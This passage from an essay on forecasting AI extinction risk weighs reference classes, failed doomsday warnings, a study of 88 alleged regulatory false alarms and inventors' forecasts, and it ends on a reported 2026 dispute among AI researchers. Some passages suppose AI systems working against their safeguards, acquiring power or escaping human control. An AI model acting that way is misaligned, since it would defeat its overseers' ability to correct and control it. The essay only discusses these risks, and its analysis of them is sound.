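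For unprecedented problems, Yudkowsky recommends what he calls the weak inside view. The forecaster reasons about the causes at work and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the considerations strongly favor one side. Critics on the forum asked whether this had ever done better than chance. One proposed compiling old forecasts and the method behind each to see who had been right.

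Defenders of reference classes could point to predictions that coal would run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s. Someone who ignored the details and assumed that the economy would keep growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year would have done better. Yudkowsky answered with powered flight, nuclear weapons and the moon landing, which a record of past failures would have ruled out. The two sets of examples are compatible. Economic history contains many twenty-year periods that resemble one another, so it comes fairly close to meeting Yudkowsky's own condition for using a reference class, but it contains only one first flight.

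### A trend that broke

Computer chips provide a more detailed test. The speed at which a single processor could carry out instructions rose exponentially for several decades, through several changes in the underlying hardware, until the trend broke in 2004. A forecaster who relied on the earlier record would have expected the trend to continue through the next hardware change. *Model Combination and Adjustment* contrasts this with a forecast from physics that the trend would end around 2005, because engineers had not reduced the energy used per calculation fast enough to keep chips from getting too hot.

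A reader who suspected hindsight asked whether anyone had really predicted the slowdown in chip speeds, and a researcher working with Muehlhauser then went through the semiconductor industry's official forecasts. Engineers had understood the main problem, current leaking through ever smaller transistors, well before it became critical. They warned in their reports that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. Yet the tables in the same reports still showed large increases in speed until the 2007 edition, although the industry described these figures as targets, not predictions.

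So a causal argument can predict better than a long record, and people can know the right causal argument and still publish numbers that follow the trend. Causal arguments about AI don't necessarily deserve the same trust. The engineers could measure the leakage in existing transistors and calculate how it would grow, but no one can yet make a similar measurement and calculation for the chance that people will lose control of an AI system.

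### Kokotajlo's proposal

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had been enthusiastic about it until he noticed how loosely people, himself included, used it. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known forecast of AI progress appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

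He thought most of the other methods seemed fine, but they had not earned the good reputation that reference classes have. He only wanted people to say which method they were using, because "this sounds like science fiction" and "none of these 24 technologies caused a catastrophe" need different replies.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. He suggested using the word "analogy" when a new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from each other. Kokotajlo agreed and added analogy to his list of alternatives, as a method with looser standards than a reference class. He still thought his proposal would help, because someone who hears the words "reference class" is likely to ask which class and why.

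Another commenter doubted that the line was so clear, because even a forecast of this year's Christmas shopping requires a choice between the last ten years, all the years since the shopper grew up, and every Christmas of the shopper's life. That choice usually makes little difference to the forecast, but the choice of reference class can change an estimate of AI risk a thousandfold.

A commenter objected that most intellectuals pay too little attention to past cases, and that if they gave up a bad comparison they might replace it with a worse theory. His example was a popular argument that human-level AI would come soon. According to this argument, AI had matched the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with computers as powerful as a human brain. But Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached roughly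 insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had said something similar about the machines of his own day. Since people had formed the same impression several times about very different machines, the new impression deserved less trust. Someone replied that the earlier writers may have meant only that the machines were not very clever.

The commenter's class was small and informal, but it was useful because it contained earlier attempts at the same judgement. The argument from electricity to AI extinction compares cases that are less alike. In Yudkowsky's terms it is an analogy. It may be a good one, but the success of forecasting tournaments is little evidence for it.

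### Combining several classes

Muehlhauser proposes using several reference classes, weighting each by how relevant it seems, and adjusting the result for whatever is special about the case. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that there are others.

He compares this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A visitor can consult online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own general preference for Asian food, and give most weight to whichever has been the best guide before. If the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, these guides will not help much, and the visitor needs to adjust for the fruit's effect.

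A visitor who has eaten many meals can use that experience to decide how much weight to give each restaurant guide. Forecasters have no such experience of AI catastrophes, so they have to weight the reference classes by judging how AI works. One reader asked whether combining classes in this way was just another inside view. Another replied that it needn't be if the forecaster settles how to choose the classes before looking at the question, as one might decide which ten experts to consult before knowing what they think. That would stop forecasters from picking classes for the answers they give, but the chosen classes could still all give wrong answers.

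Combining classes does have one advantage over choosing among them, because no single class would be right if AI were partly like earlier technologies and partly like a new species. In the comments, Muehlhauser describes research in which statistical methods did better when they allowed for mixtures of models than when they assumed exactly one model was correct. But those methods could learn the best mixture from data.

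### The claim that AI extinction has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor reject reference-class arguments about AI risk. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call human extinction from AI "an event like no other" and say it has no reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor immediately qualify this as "a matter of degree, not kind". A forecast from past cases is reliable only to the extent that the process that produced those cases resembles the one that will produce the new case. Coin tosses are at the reliable end of the scale. Car insurance is a little less reliable, since choosing a different set of past accidents might change an estimate by 20 per cent. Political events are harder. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Tetlock argues that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international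 agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is much harder still to forecast this way. They have looked at the usual reference classes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and think none of them helps to show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster without a reference class could calculate the risk from a theory, but nobody has an adequate theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, although they had spent months trying to persuade one another.

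Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell who is right from forecasters' good records on other questions, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the forecaster without this limit is better by one common scoring rule, and a trillion by another.

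Those figures depend heavily on the set-up, in which only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to tell the two people apart. If both people answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first scoring rule. It is therefore possible in principle to detect whether someone exaggerates rare risks. But the questions would have to be about events that people can check, such as bank failures or earthquakes, and someone who is good at those may not be good at judging AI.

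Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, but they do object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others because of a danger of extinction, whereas Price, with his "low bar", put it on people who want to dismiss such a danger.

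They and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything else to do with AI, but they agree that its worst dangers have no good reference class.

### Whether this fits with comparing AI to electricity

A year after that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which relies on the history of electricity. It may look inconsistent to deny that AI extinction has a reference class and then place AI in the same class as electricity.

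Their best answer is already in the 2024 essay, which accepts that past breakthroughs and disasters can provide "qualitative insights" but not numbers. The history of factory motors shows that the need to reorganise work can cause delay, and people can check whether it is doing so in offices and hospitals today without estimating the probability of extinction. There are also several fairly similar past cases of firms reorganising around a technology, but none of extinction, so a person can consistently use electricity to predict how fast firms will reorganise while refusing to use it to estimate the risk of extinction.

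The answer works, but it limits what the essay can say about policy. The essay claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

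Governments can't always avoid relying on a probability by declining to state one. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 billion and prevent a possible disaster that would cause $1 trillion in losses. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, rejecting the restriction makes sense only if the chance of the disaster is below 1 in 1,000. A government that rejects it has acted as though the chance were that low, even if no official wrote down a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies such as better defences against hacking, which are worth having however unlikely the disaster is. Such policies avoid this difficulty where they are available, but they don't help a government that has to decide whether to permit a particular system.

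Another reader raised a problem that supports the essay. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that people do nothing about it, but AI risk has no such baseline, because making a system controllable is part of making a product that customers want. A forecast of extinction from AI therefore has to include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it.

Electricity's clean record has the same problem, because it reflects both the technology and the rules that insurers and engineers wrote for it. Someone who uses that record to argue that AI needs no special precautions is assuming that those rules made no difference.

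### Testing general-purpose technologies as a class

Reference classes can predict outcomes because things that look alike often share the hidden causes of an outcome. Different textbook projects, for example, run late for similar reasons. The arguments on all sides suggest four ways to check whether the members of a class share causes like this, or whether someone has picked the class for the answer it gives.

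One test of a reference class is whether people defined it before they knew the outcomes or, failing that, without regard to them. The class of general-purpose technologies does fairly well on this test. The economists who defined the concept and drew up the list of 24 were not trying to make AI look safe, but the people who apply the class to AI risk already knew its record when they chose it. A list of past panics does much worse, because its compilers usually include only fears now known to have been groundless.

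Another check is whether belonging to the class helps cause the outcome. Muehlhauser makes this his main condition for using an outside view, and it is similar to Bartha's test for analogies. Being general-purpose helps explain why a technology takes decades to raise productivity, but not why it would cause no catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's condition is that the new case should be no more unlike the old ones than they are unlike each other. AI easily meets it among the 24 technologies, which include bronze, writing and the domestication of plants, since AI has far more in common with the computer than bronze does. But AI meets it only because the class is so mixed, which is a good reason not to trust the class average. AI stands out from the tighter group of steam, electricity and computing, since none of the three chose its own methods or worked against its safeguards. The condition is useful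 only if the comparison is limited to features that affect the outcome.

The most demanding check is to leave out one member of the class and see whether the others predict what happened to it. The class has some success in predicting slow productivity gains. Someone who knew only about steam and electricity would have expected computers to take decades to make businesses much more productive, and David's work suggests they would have been about right.

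The results for catastrophe are much less impressive. Under the narrow rule for counting harm, none of the 24 technologies caused a catastrophe, so predicting each one's outcome from the other 23 always gives the right answer. The same test would work equally well on a list of 24 kitchen utensils, so this success is no evidence that general-purpose technologies are the right class for AI.

Under the broad rule, the sailing ship counts as a catastrophe, and the class predicts badly. If the ship is left out, the other 23 technologies include no catastrophes, so Laplace's rule gives the ship a risk of 1/25, or 4 per cent. If any other technology is left out, the remaining 23 include the ship, so the omitted technology gets a risk of 2/25, or 8 per cent. The one technology that led to a catastrophe therefore gets half the risk of writing or the water wheel. To do better, a forecaster in 1492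 would have needed to know what diseases the sailors carried and that people across the Atlantic had no immunity to them.

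## How past warnings and inventors' forecasts turned out

According to premise 5, people, including inventors, hardly ever foresee the harm that a new technology will do. The evidence for this premise is a record of forecasts rather than of technologies. It consists of warnings that a technology would end civilisation and inventors' expectations for their own inventions.

### The sceptics' list

Miron's list of failed predictions begins in 1946, when the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". He leaves out the start of the sentence, which is "If war breaks out, atomic bombs will be used" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). The committee's prediction was conditional on war breaking out.

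That sentence was one of six statements, and the ones about the weapon itself are easier to check and were mostly right. The committee said that other nations could discover how to make the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It said that bombs would become more destructive, and in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It also said that bombs could already be made cheaply and in large numbers, which was premature. The United States had only about ten at the time, but it had more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s.

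The political statements did worse. Nuclear-armed states fought in Korea and Vietnam without using the bomb. If the committee meant any such war, it was wrong, and if it meant a world war, the claim is untested. It also said that the only solution was international control of atomic energy and, eventually, the abolition of war, but civilisation has lasted eighty years without either.

In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds of another world war at six to four on, or 60 per cent, according to Papers Past's *Prospects of Peace*. A news report in International Socialist Review (1958) said he gave humanity an even chance of existing in forty years. When someone quoted him as saying that extinction was more likely than survival, Russell (1959) replied that he had said the chances "were even". In his interview in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he put the odds at "about three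 to one against survival" to the end of the century. Spread evenly over the years, the 1958 figure is a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year and the 1963 figure about 3.7 per cent.

Russell had also told a rally in October 1961 that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. When Playboy reminded him of this, he said that they had been extremely lucky, which he could have said after any outcome he survived. Still, the warning was less foolish than it sounds, because the Cuban missile crisis took place a year later, in October 1962.

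The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and harvests grew faster than the population. Ehrlich wrote that no emergency programme could prevent the famines, so he can't use the defence people sometimes make of failed warnings, that they prompted the action that prevented the disaster.

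The most exact deadline came from the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a curve to world population growth and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers met in Vienna on that day. Von Foerster was not entirely serious and chose the date partly because it was his birthday. Still, his curve stayed fairly close to the actual population for forty years. It gives about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, but nearly 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion.

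Several of Miron's other examples are dismissals of a new technology rather than warnings about it. He quotes the computer manufacturer Ken Olsen, who said in 1977 that nobody had a reason to keep a computer at home, and the economist Paul Krugman, who expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine. He also quotes the astronomer Clifford Stoll on online shopping and Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, on the iPhone. All four underestimated the technology, so if their predictions support any rule, it is to distrust such dismissals. They aren't evidence for Miron's conclusion that catastrophic predictions overestimate harm, because none of them predicted a catastrophe.

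### Why people keep expecting the end

Landau-Taylor, who wrote Palladium's history of these predictions, thinks so many similar fears suggest a common cause. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or even after the 1860s, when trains and electric light changed city life. A few intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took no interest. Fear of a technological apocalypse became common only after the First World War, which he says destroyed a widespread belief that humanity was progressing beyond such things.

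In his account, the belief has stayed the same since then while the technology has changed. People first feared that atomic bombs would end civilisation by blowing up its cities. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a bomb designed to spread long-lasting fallout, and people then feared that a nuclear war would make the whole Earth radioactive. That was implausible, because weather spreads fallout very unevenly. In the 1980s fear of nuclear winter took its place, and fears of pollution gave way to fears of global warming. He also thinks the Second World War only seemed to vindicate the doomsayers, because it killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

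The dates are open to question. In 1898 the Polish banker Ivan Bloch argued in a long study that modern rifles and artillery would turn the next great war into a siege between trenches, followed by famine, bankruptcy and social collapse. The forum post *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in which the narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and will "drive men altogether out of the field". But the narrator then admits that nobody holds such views, which fits Landau-Taylor's claim that the fear was not yet popular.

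Even if he is right about why people believe in disaster, that doesn't show whether the belief is true, as he accepts in his essay. The First World War was also a fairly good reason for people to change their minds about industrial weapons.

One reader of the Eliot chapter suggested that if people could fear intelligent machines in 1879, today's fears can't depend much on the details of today's AI. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, yet the Wright brothers could still have had technical grounds for thinking theirs would fly. The first reader then narrowed the claim to people who think disaster is probable, not just possible. That seems fair, because a 150-year-old idea can show that something is conceivable, but calling it likely requires newer evidence.

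### Warnings that were right, and warnings that people acted on

Bloch was largely right. The First World War became a war of trenches and brought down four empires. Some people who warned in the 1930s about the bombing of cities were also right about the bombing, and Palladium credits them for this, but they greatly overestimated its strategic effects.

Landau-Taylor's list also includes global warming, but he distinguishes the scientists' projections from the popular belief that the planet will become uninhabitable. In a study published in 2020, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections that scientists had made since 1970. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for actual emissions of carbon dioxide and other pollutants. A count of failed warnings therefore depends on which version of each warning is included.

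Other forecasts haven't reached their deadlines yet. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned about resource depletion and pollution, predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. Sceptics can already say that metals and food have become more abundant since then, which is evidence against the book's reasoning.

People prevented some predicted disasters by heeding the warnings. Speakers at the Vienna conference gave the ozone layer and acid rain as examples, according to Hindustan Times. Palladium counts pollution among the failed apocalypses and says that the normal operation of industry could solve it, but also says that most wealthy countries made scrubbers, lined landfills and similar improvements compulsory in the 1970s. If governments had to force companies to clean up, the warnings about pollution may have helped prevent what they predicted.

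This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that a disaster would have happened without their warning. One way to check the claim is to look at places that did less about the warning. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and had few serious failures, so the danger was probably smaller than many people feared, although both countries also benefited from software that others had already repaired. Everyone shares the ozone layer, so no such comparison is possible there, but scientists could measure the damage directly.

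A warning can also help create the danger. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, they also urged him to start American research at once. The United States went on to build a bomb, though Germany never came close to building one. Some people at the Vienna conference feared that warnings about AI advertise its power in the same way.

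### What survival says about a stated risk

The world's survival is evidence against Russell's estimate of a 75 per cent risk, but it does not refute the estimate, which left a one in four chance of survival. Suppose that someone in 1963 had put the risk at 5 per cent. Survival was 95 per cent likely on that view and 25 per cent likely on Russell's, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of 3.8. A person who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now be about 79 per cent confident in the lower one. If the lower estimate had been 0.1 per cent, that confidence would be about 80 per cent, so survival hardly helps to choose between 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

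Near misses are also evidence. Russell told Playboy that a meteor might show up on a radar screen and that someone would press the button. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Russell had described this kind of error quite well, but he was wrong about how the officer would respond.

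Many failed warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they concern different dangers. Ten failed predictions of the same nuclear war count as one failure. If experts gave each of five independent disasters an even chance, and those odds were right, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that none of them happened. The sceptics are right that people who predict near-certain doom have a terrible record.

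The same list is much weaker evidence against warnings that give disaster a modest probability. If five independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none did. Most AI researchers who worry about extinction give figures nearer to 10 per cent than to Ehrlich's certainty, so his failed forecast is only weak evidence against theirs.

### A study of 88 alleged false alarms

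People who list failed warnings usually choose the cases themselves. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked every item on such lists from environmental and health regulation and published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner later gave a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

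They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them from a few books and reports by critics of regulation. They compared each case with international scientific reviews or, where there were none, with national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had given scientists at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

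Only four of the 88 met both conditions. The table gives a count of the verdicts in the chapter's full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
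| Acting on the risk created another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms have little in common. The sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. In 1971 American officials correctly expected a maize disease to return, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. In the third case, officials were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

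The fourth, the swine flu of 1976, was partly a failure of reference-class reasoning. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one died. No new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic, and epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, since the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, some of whom died as a result. The epidemic never came. Even so, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists believed and how many people a real epidemic might have killed.

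The figure of 4 in 88, about 5 per cent, understates how often warnings are false, because more than a third of the cases were undecided and the definition leaves out alarms that no government acted on, however baseless. Among the cases with a clear verdict, 4 in 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the share to 15 in 43, or 35 per cent. That is probably too high, because those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

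The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria were lopsided. He points out that risks were sometimes classified as real based on an assumption that children had swallowed contaminated soil, or on a statistical association that might not be causal. He argues that under such rules, even a risk that doesn't exist can count as real. Some of the verdicts support him. For example, the study lists monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although most food-safety authorities consider this flavouring safe in normal amounts.

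The study is most useful as a check on the lists. Critics of regulation had picked these 88 cases as good examples of needless alarm, including the ozone layer, acid rain and passive smoking. Even if Cox is right about half of the 28 real risks, the people who compiled the lists were wrong surprisingly often. The European Environment Agency had also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution for a 2001 report, and received none it could use.

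None of this shows how often warnings of extinction prove correct. Most disputes over hazards like saccharin and secondhand smoke end eventually, because toxicologists can test more rats and doctors can count cancers among smokers' spouses. But a warning of extinction can remain unresolved for a very long time.

### Edison and the phonograph

Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers and now invests in technology companies, argues that inventors are bad at predicting how people will use their inventions. The usual example is Thomas Edison, who supposedly had no idea that people would want to play music on his phonograph.

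In *The Phonograph and Its Future*, published in the *North American Review* in 1878, Edison predicted that people would use the phonograph mainly for letters and other dictation, but also a great deal for music. He also suggested spoken books for the blind, talking toys and clocks, recordings of family members' voices, and a way to preserve languages. Nearly all of these exist today.

Edison ranked the uses wrongly. According to Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he sold phonographs as office dictating machines, disliked it when others turned them into coin-operated music players, and took about twenty years to accept that music was the main use. The story partly supports Andreessen's claim, because it shows that an inventor can think of the right use and still fail to see which one customers will pay for.

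The Edison story has little to do with danger. Edison had no special knowledge of the tastes and prices that determined whether people would prefer songs to dictated letters. But a boiler's designer may know better than anyone whether it will burst at a given pressure. To judge inventors' warnings, we need cases in which they predicted harm or promised there would be none.

### Eight inventors' forecasts

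The table covers eight well-known forecasts by people who invented a technology or did the science behind it.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Edison, 1878 | The phonograph would be mainly for dictation | Music became the main use | Wrong about use; no forecast of harm |
| Alfred Nobel, inventor of dynamite, 1892 | Nations would disband their troops once two armies could destroy each other in a second | Two world wars; states with nuclear weapons kept their armies | Overlooked harm |
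| Thomas Midgley, chemist, 1924 and 1930 | Leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants were safe | Lead harmed people for decades; CFCs damaged the ozone layer | Denied one harm and overlooked another |
| Ernest Rutherford, nuclear physicist, 1933 | Hopes of useful power from atoms were "moonshine" | A working reactor in 1942 and a bomb in 1945 | Underestimated the power, and so the harm |
| Leo Szilard, with Einstein, 1939 | One bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port | Aircraft dropped two such bombs on cities in 1945 | About right |
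| Alexander Fleming, discoverer of penicillin, 1945 | Patients who took too little would breed resistant bacteria | Resistance became common within years | About right |
| Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, 1950 | Automatic machines would cause worse unemployment than the 1930s | They did not | Exaggerated harm |
| Paul Berg and the Asilomar biologists, 1974–75 | Microbes with altered DNA might spread disease | No known outbreak | Probably exaggerated harm |

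Midgley had a better excuse for his mistake about CFCs than for his mistake about the lead additive. He washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was harmless, though he had suffered from lead poisoning the year before and public-health scientists were warning against it. To demonstrate CFCs, he inhaled some and blew out a candle, which correctly showed that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable. Nobody knew until 1974 what CFCs did in the upper atmosphere.

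Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep watch on the subject in case it mattered in war. Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and had the British navy keep his patent secret. Two leading physicists therefore took opposite positions on the same question in the same month, and no one could have decided which to believe from their expertise alone.

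The biologists' warning is the hardest to judge. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside them. A good safety record under those rules might only show that the rules worked, but the American authorities began to relax them within a few years, and millions of experiments later there has still been no known outbreak. The original fear was therefore probably too great, though the biologists had described the danger as a possibility that needed study and dropped the fear as evidence came in.

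Several of these people predicted what the technology could do better than they predicted how other people would respond. Nobel correctly expected armies to acquire far more destructive weapons, but he thought this would stop them from fighting. Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had thought their aeroplane would make further wars practically impossible. Wiener foresaw how much work machines could take over but not how many new jobs would appear. The Emergency Committee had the same mixed record. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) reports that almost all of its members had worked on the bomb. Rutherford and Midgley are exceptions, since they misjudged the physics and chemistry.

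### Why these cases are not a base rate

Leaving out Edison, the table has three inventors who missed or denied a harm, two who were about right and two who exaggerated. Those numbers mean very little because the cases are famous ones, and people are more likely to retell a forecast that was spectacularly wrong than one that was dull and accurate.

Selective retelling can make inventors' forecasts look much worse than they were. Suppose that inventors get only one forecast in ten badly wrong, but that writers are twenty times as likely to repeat a bad forecast as a sound one. Out of 100 forecasts, the 10 bad ones would produce 200 anecdotes for every 90 produced by the sound ones. Failures would then make up about 69 per cent of the anecdotes in circulation, but only 10 per cent of the forecasts.

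Finding the true rate would require collecting forecasts before looking at the outcomes, as researchers have done for technology forecasts in general. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and a co-author listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had.

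In 2013, Fye and colleagues compared many published forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an invention too early as too late. Forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. The finding about experts is mildly reassuring, since the argument over catastrophe is mostly about whether one will happen.

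Forecasts about AI itself have a less encouraging record. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'.

All these studies are about the arrival of inventions, not the damage they do. In a 2019 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that we know little about the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more, because people rarely state them precisely enough to score and rarely say how confident they are. We therefore have no good measurement of how well inventors judge long-term consequences.

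### Whether inventors overlook harm or exaggerate it

With that caution, there are reasons to expect inventors to overlook harm more often. They test for the problems they can think of, as Midgley did with his candle, but many of the worst harms appear only when millions of people use the product. They usually want the invention to succeed, and often own part of it. Someone who is sure an idea is dangerous may also choose not to pursue it, and so never become known as its inventor.

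Other pressures can lead inventors and scientists to overstate danger. Inventors tend to overrate the power of their work, which may lead them to expect too much harm as well as too much benefit. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Scientists who want attention or money for a cause also have some reason to make the danger vivid. Einstein wrote to the public on behalf of the Emergency Committee to ask for $1,000,000, though he wanted it for education about the bomb and not for himself.

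The direction matters for premise 5, because inventors can have a poor record of spotting harm and still give warnings that deserve attention. Suppose 10 technologies in 100 do serious damage, and inventors warn about three of those 10 and three of the other 90. They miss seven of the 10 dangers, but half of their six warnings are correct. A technology they warn about therefore has a 50 per cent chance of doing serious damage, compared with 10 per cent across all 100.

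If the same inventors had also warned about 27 of the harmless technologies, only three of their 30 warnings, or 10 per cent, would have been correct. That is the same as the base rate, so their warnings would be worthless as evidence. Premise 5 therefore depends on how often inventors warn about harmless technologies, and nobody seems to have counted. The anecdotes about Nobel and Midgley don't supply that figure, because they concern dangers that inventors missed.

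## What AI developers' warnings are worth as evidence

Nobody has counted how often inventors raise false alarms, so the historical record doesn't help much in deciding how much weight a warning about AI deserves. It is more useful to ask what the people giving the warning can know, and whether they would have given it even if there were no danger. Both questions came up in the dispute that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

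### The dispute of September 2026

Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said his colleagues were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. He also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wanted American laboratories to agree on a slower pace and thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

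Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. When he backed Coxon and gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent, he added that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it. Coxon also distinguished present from future risk, telling CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

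Other insiders agreed with them. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Geoffrey Hinton gave his support on the BBC's *Newsnight* the day after Coxon resigned. A senior Pentagon official, however, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

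Philip Ball points out in Prospect that Coxon was a junior researcher and that his warning wasn't new, since Bostrom had published a book about the danger in 2014. Ball thinks the real objection is to how the industry frames the debate, not to the percentages. The linguist Emily Bender says in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that predictions of doom and of utopia are the same story. In both, all-powerful machines are inevitable and nearly here, so customers should buy them soon. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), broadcast as Anthropic's shares began trading in November, she urged regulators to deal with the harm AI is already doing to the environment, workers, education and healthcare.

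Thomas Dekeyser, who wrote a history of people who refused new machines, said in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that talk of existential risk benefits companies looking for investment. When the presenter asked which earlier advance was similar to AI, he suggested electricity.

Some of these objections are about priorities. Regulators might do more good by dealing with water shortages and lost jobs than by preparing for superintelligence, but that wouldn't make extinction any less likely. Two other objections, that AI developers lack the relevant expertise and that they have reasons to exaggerate, do bear on the probability.

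### Four questions in one estimate

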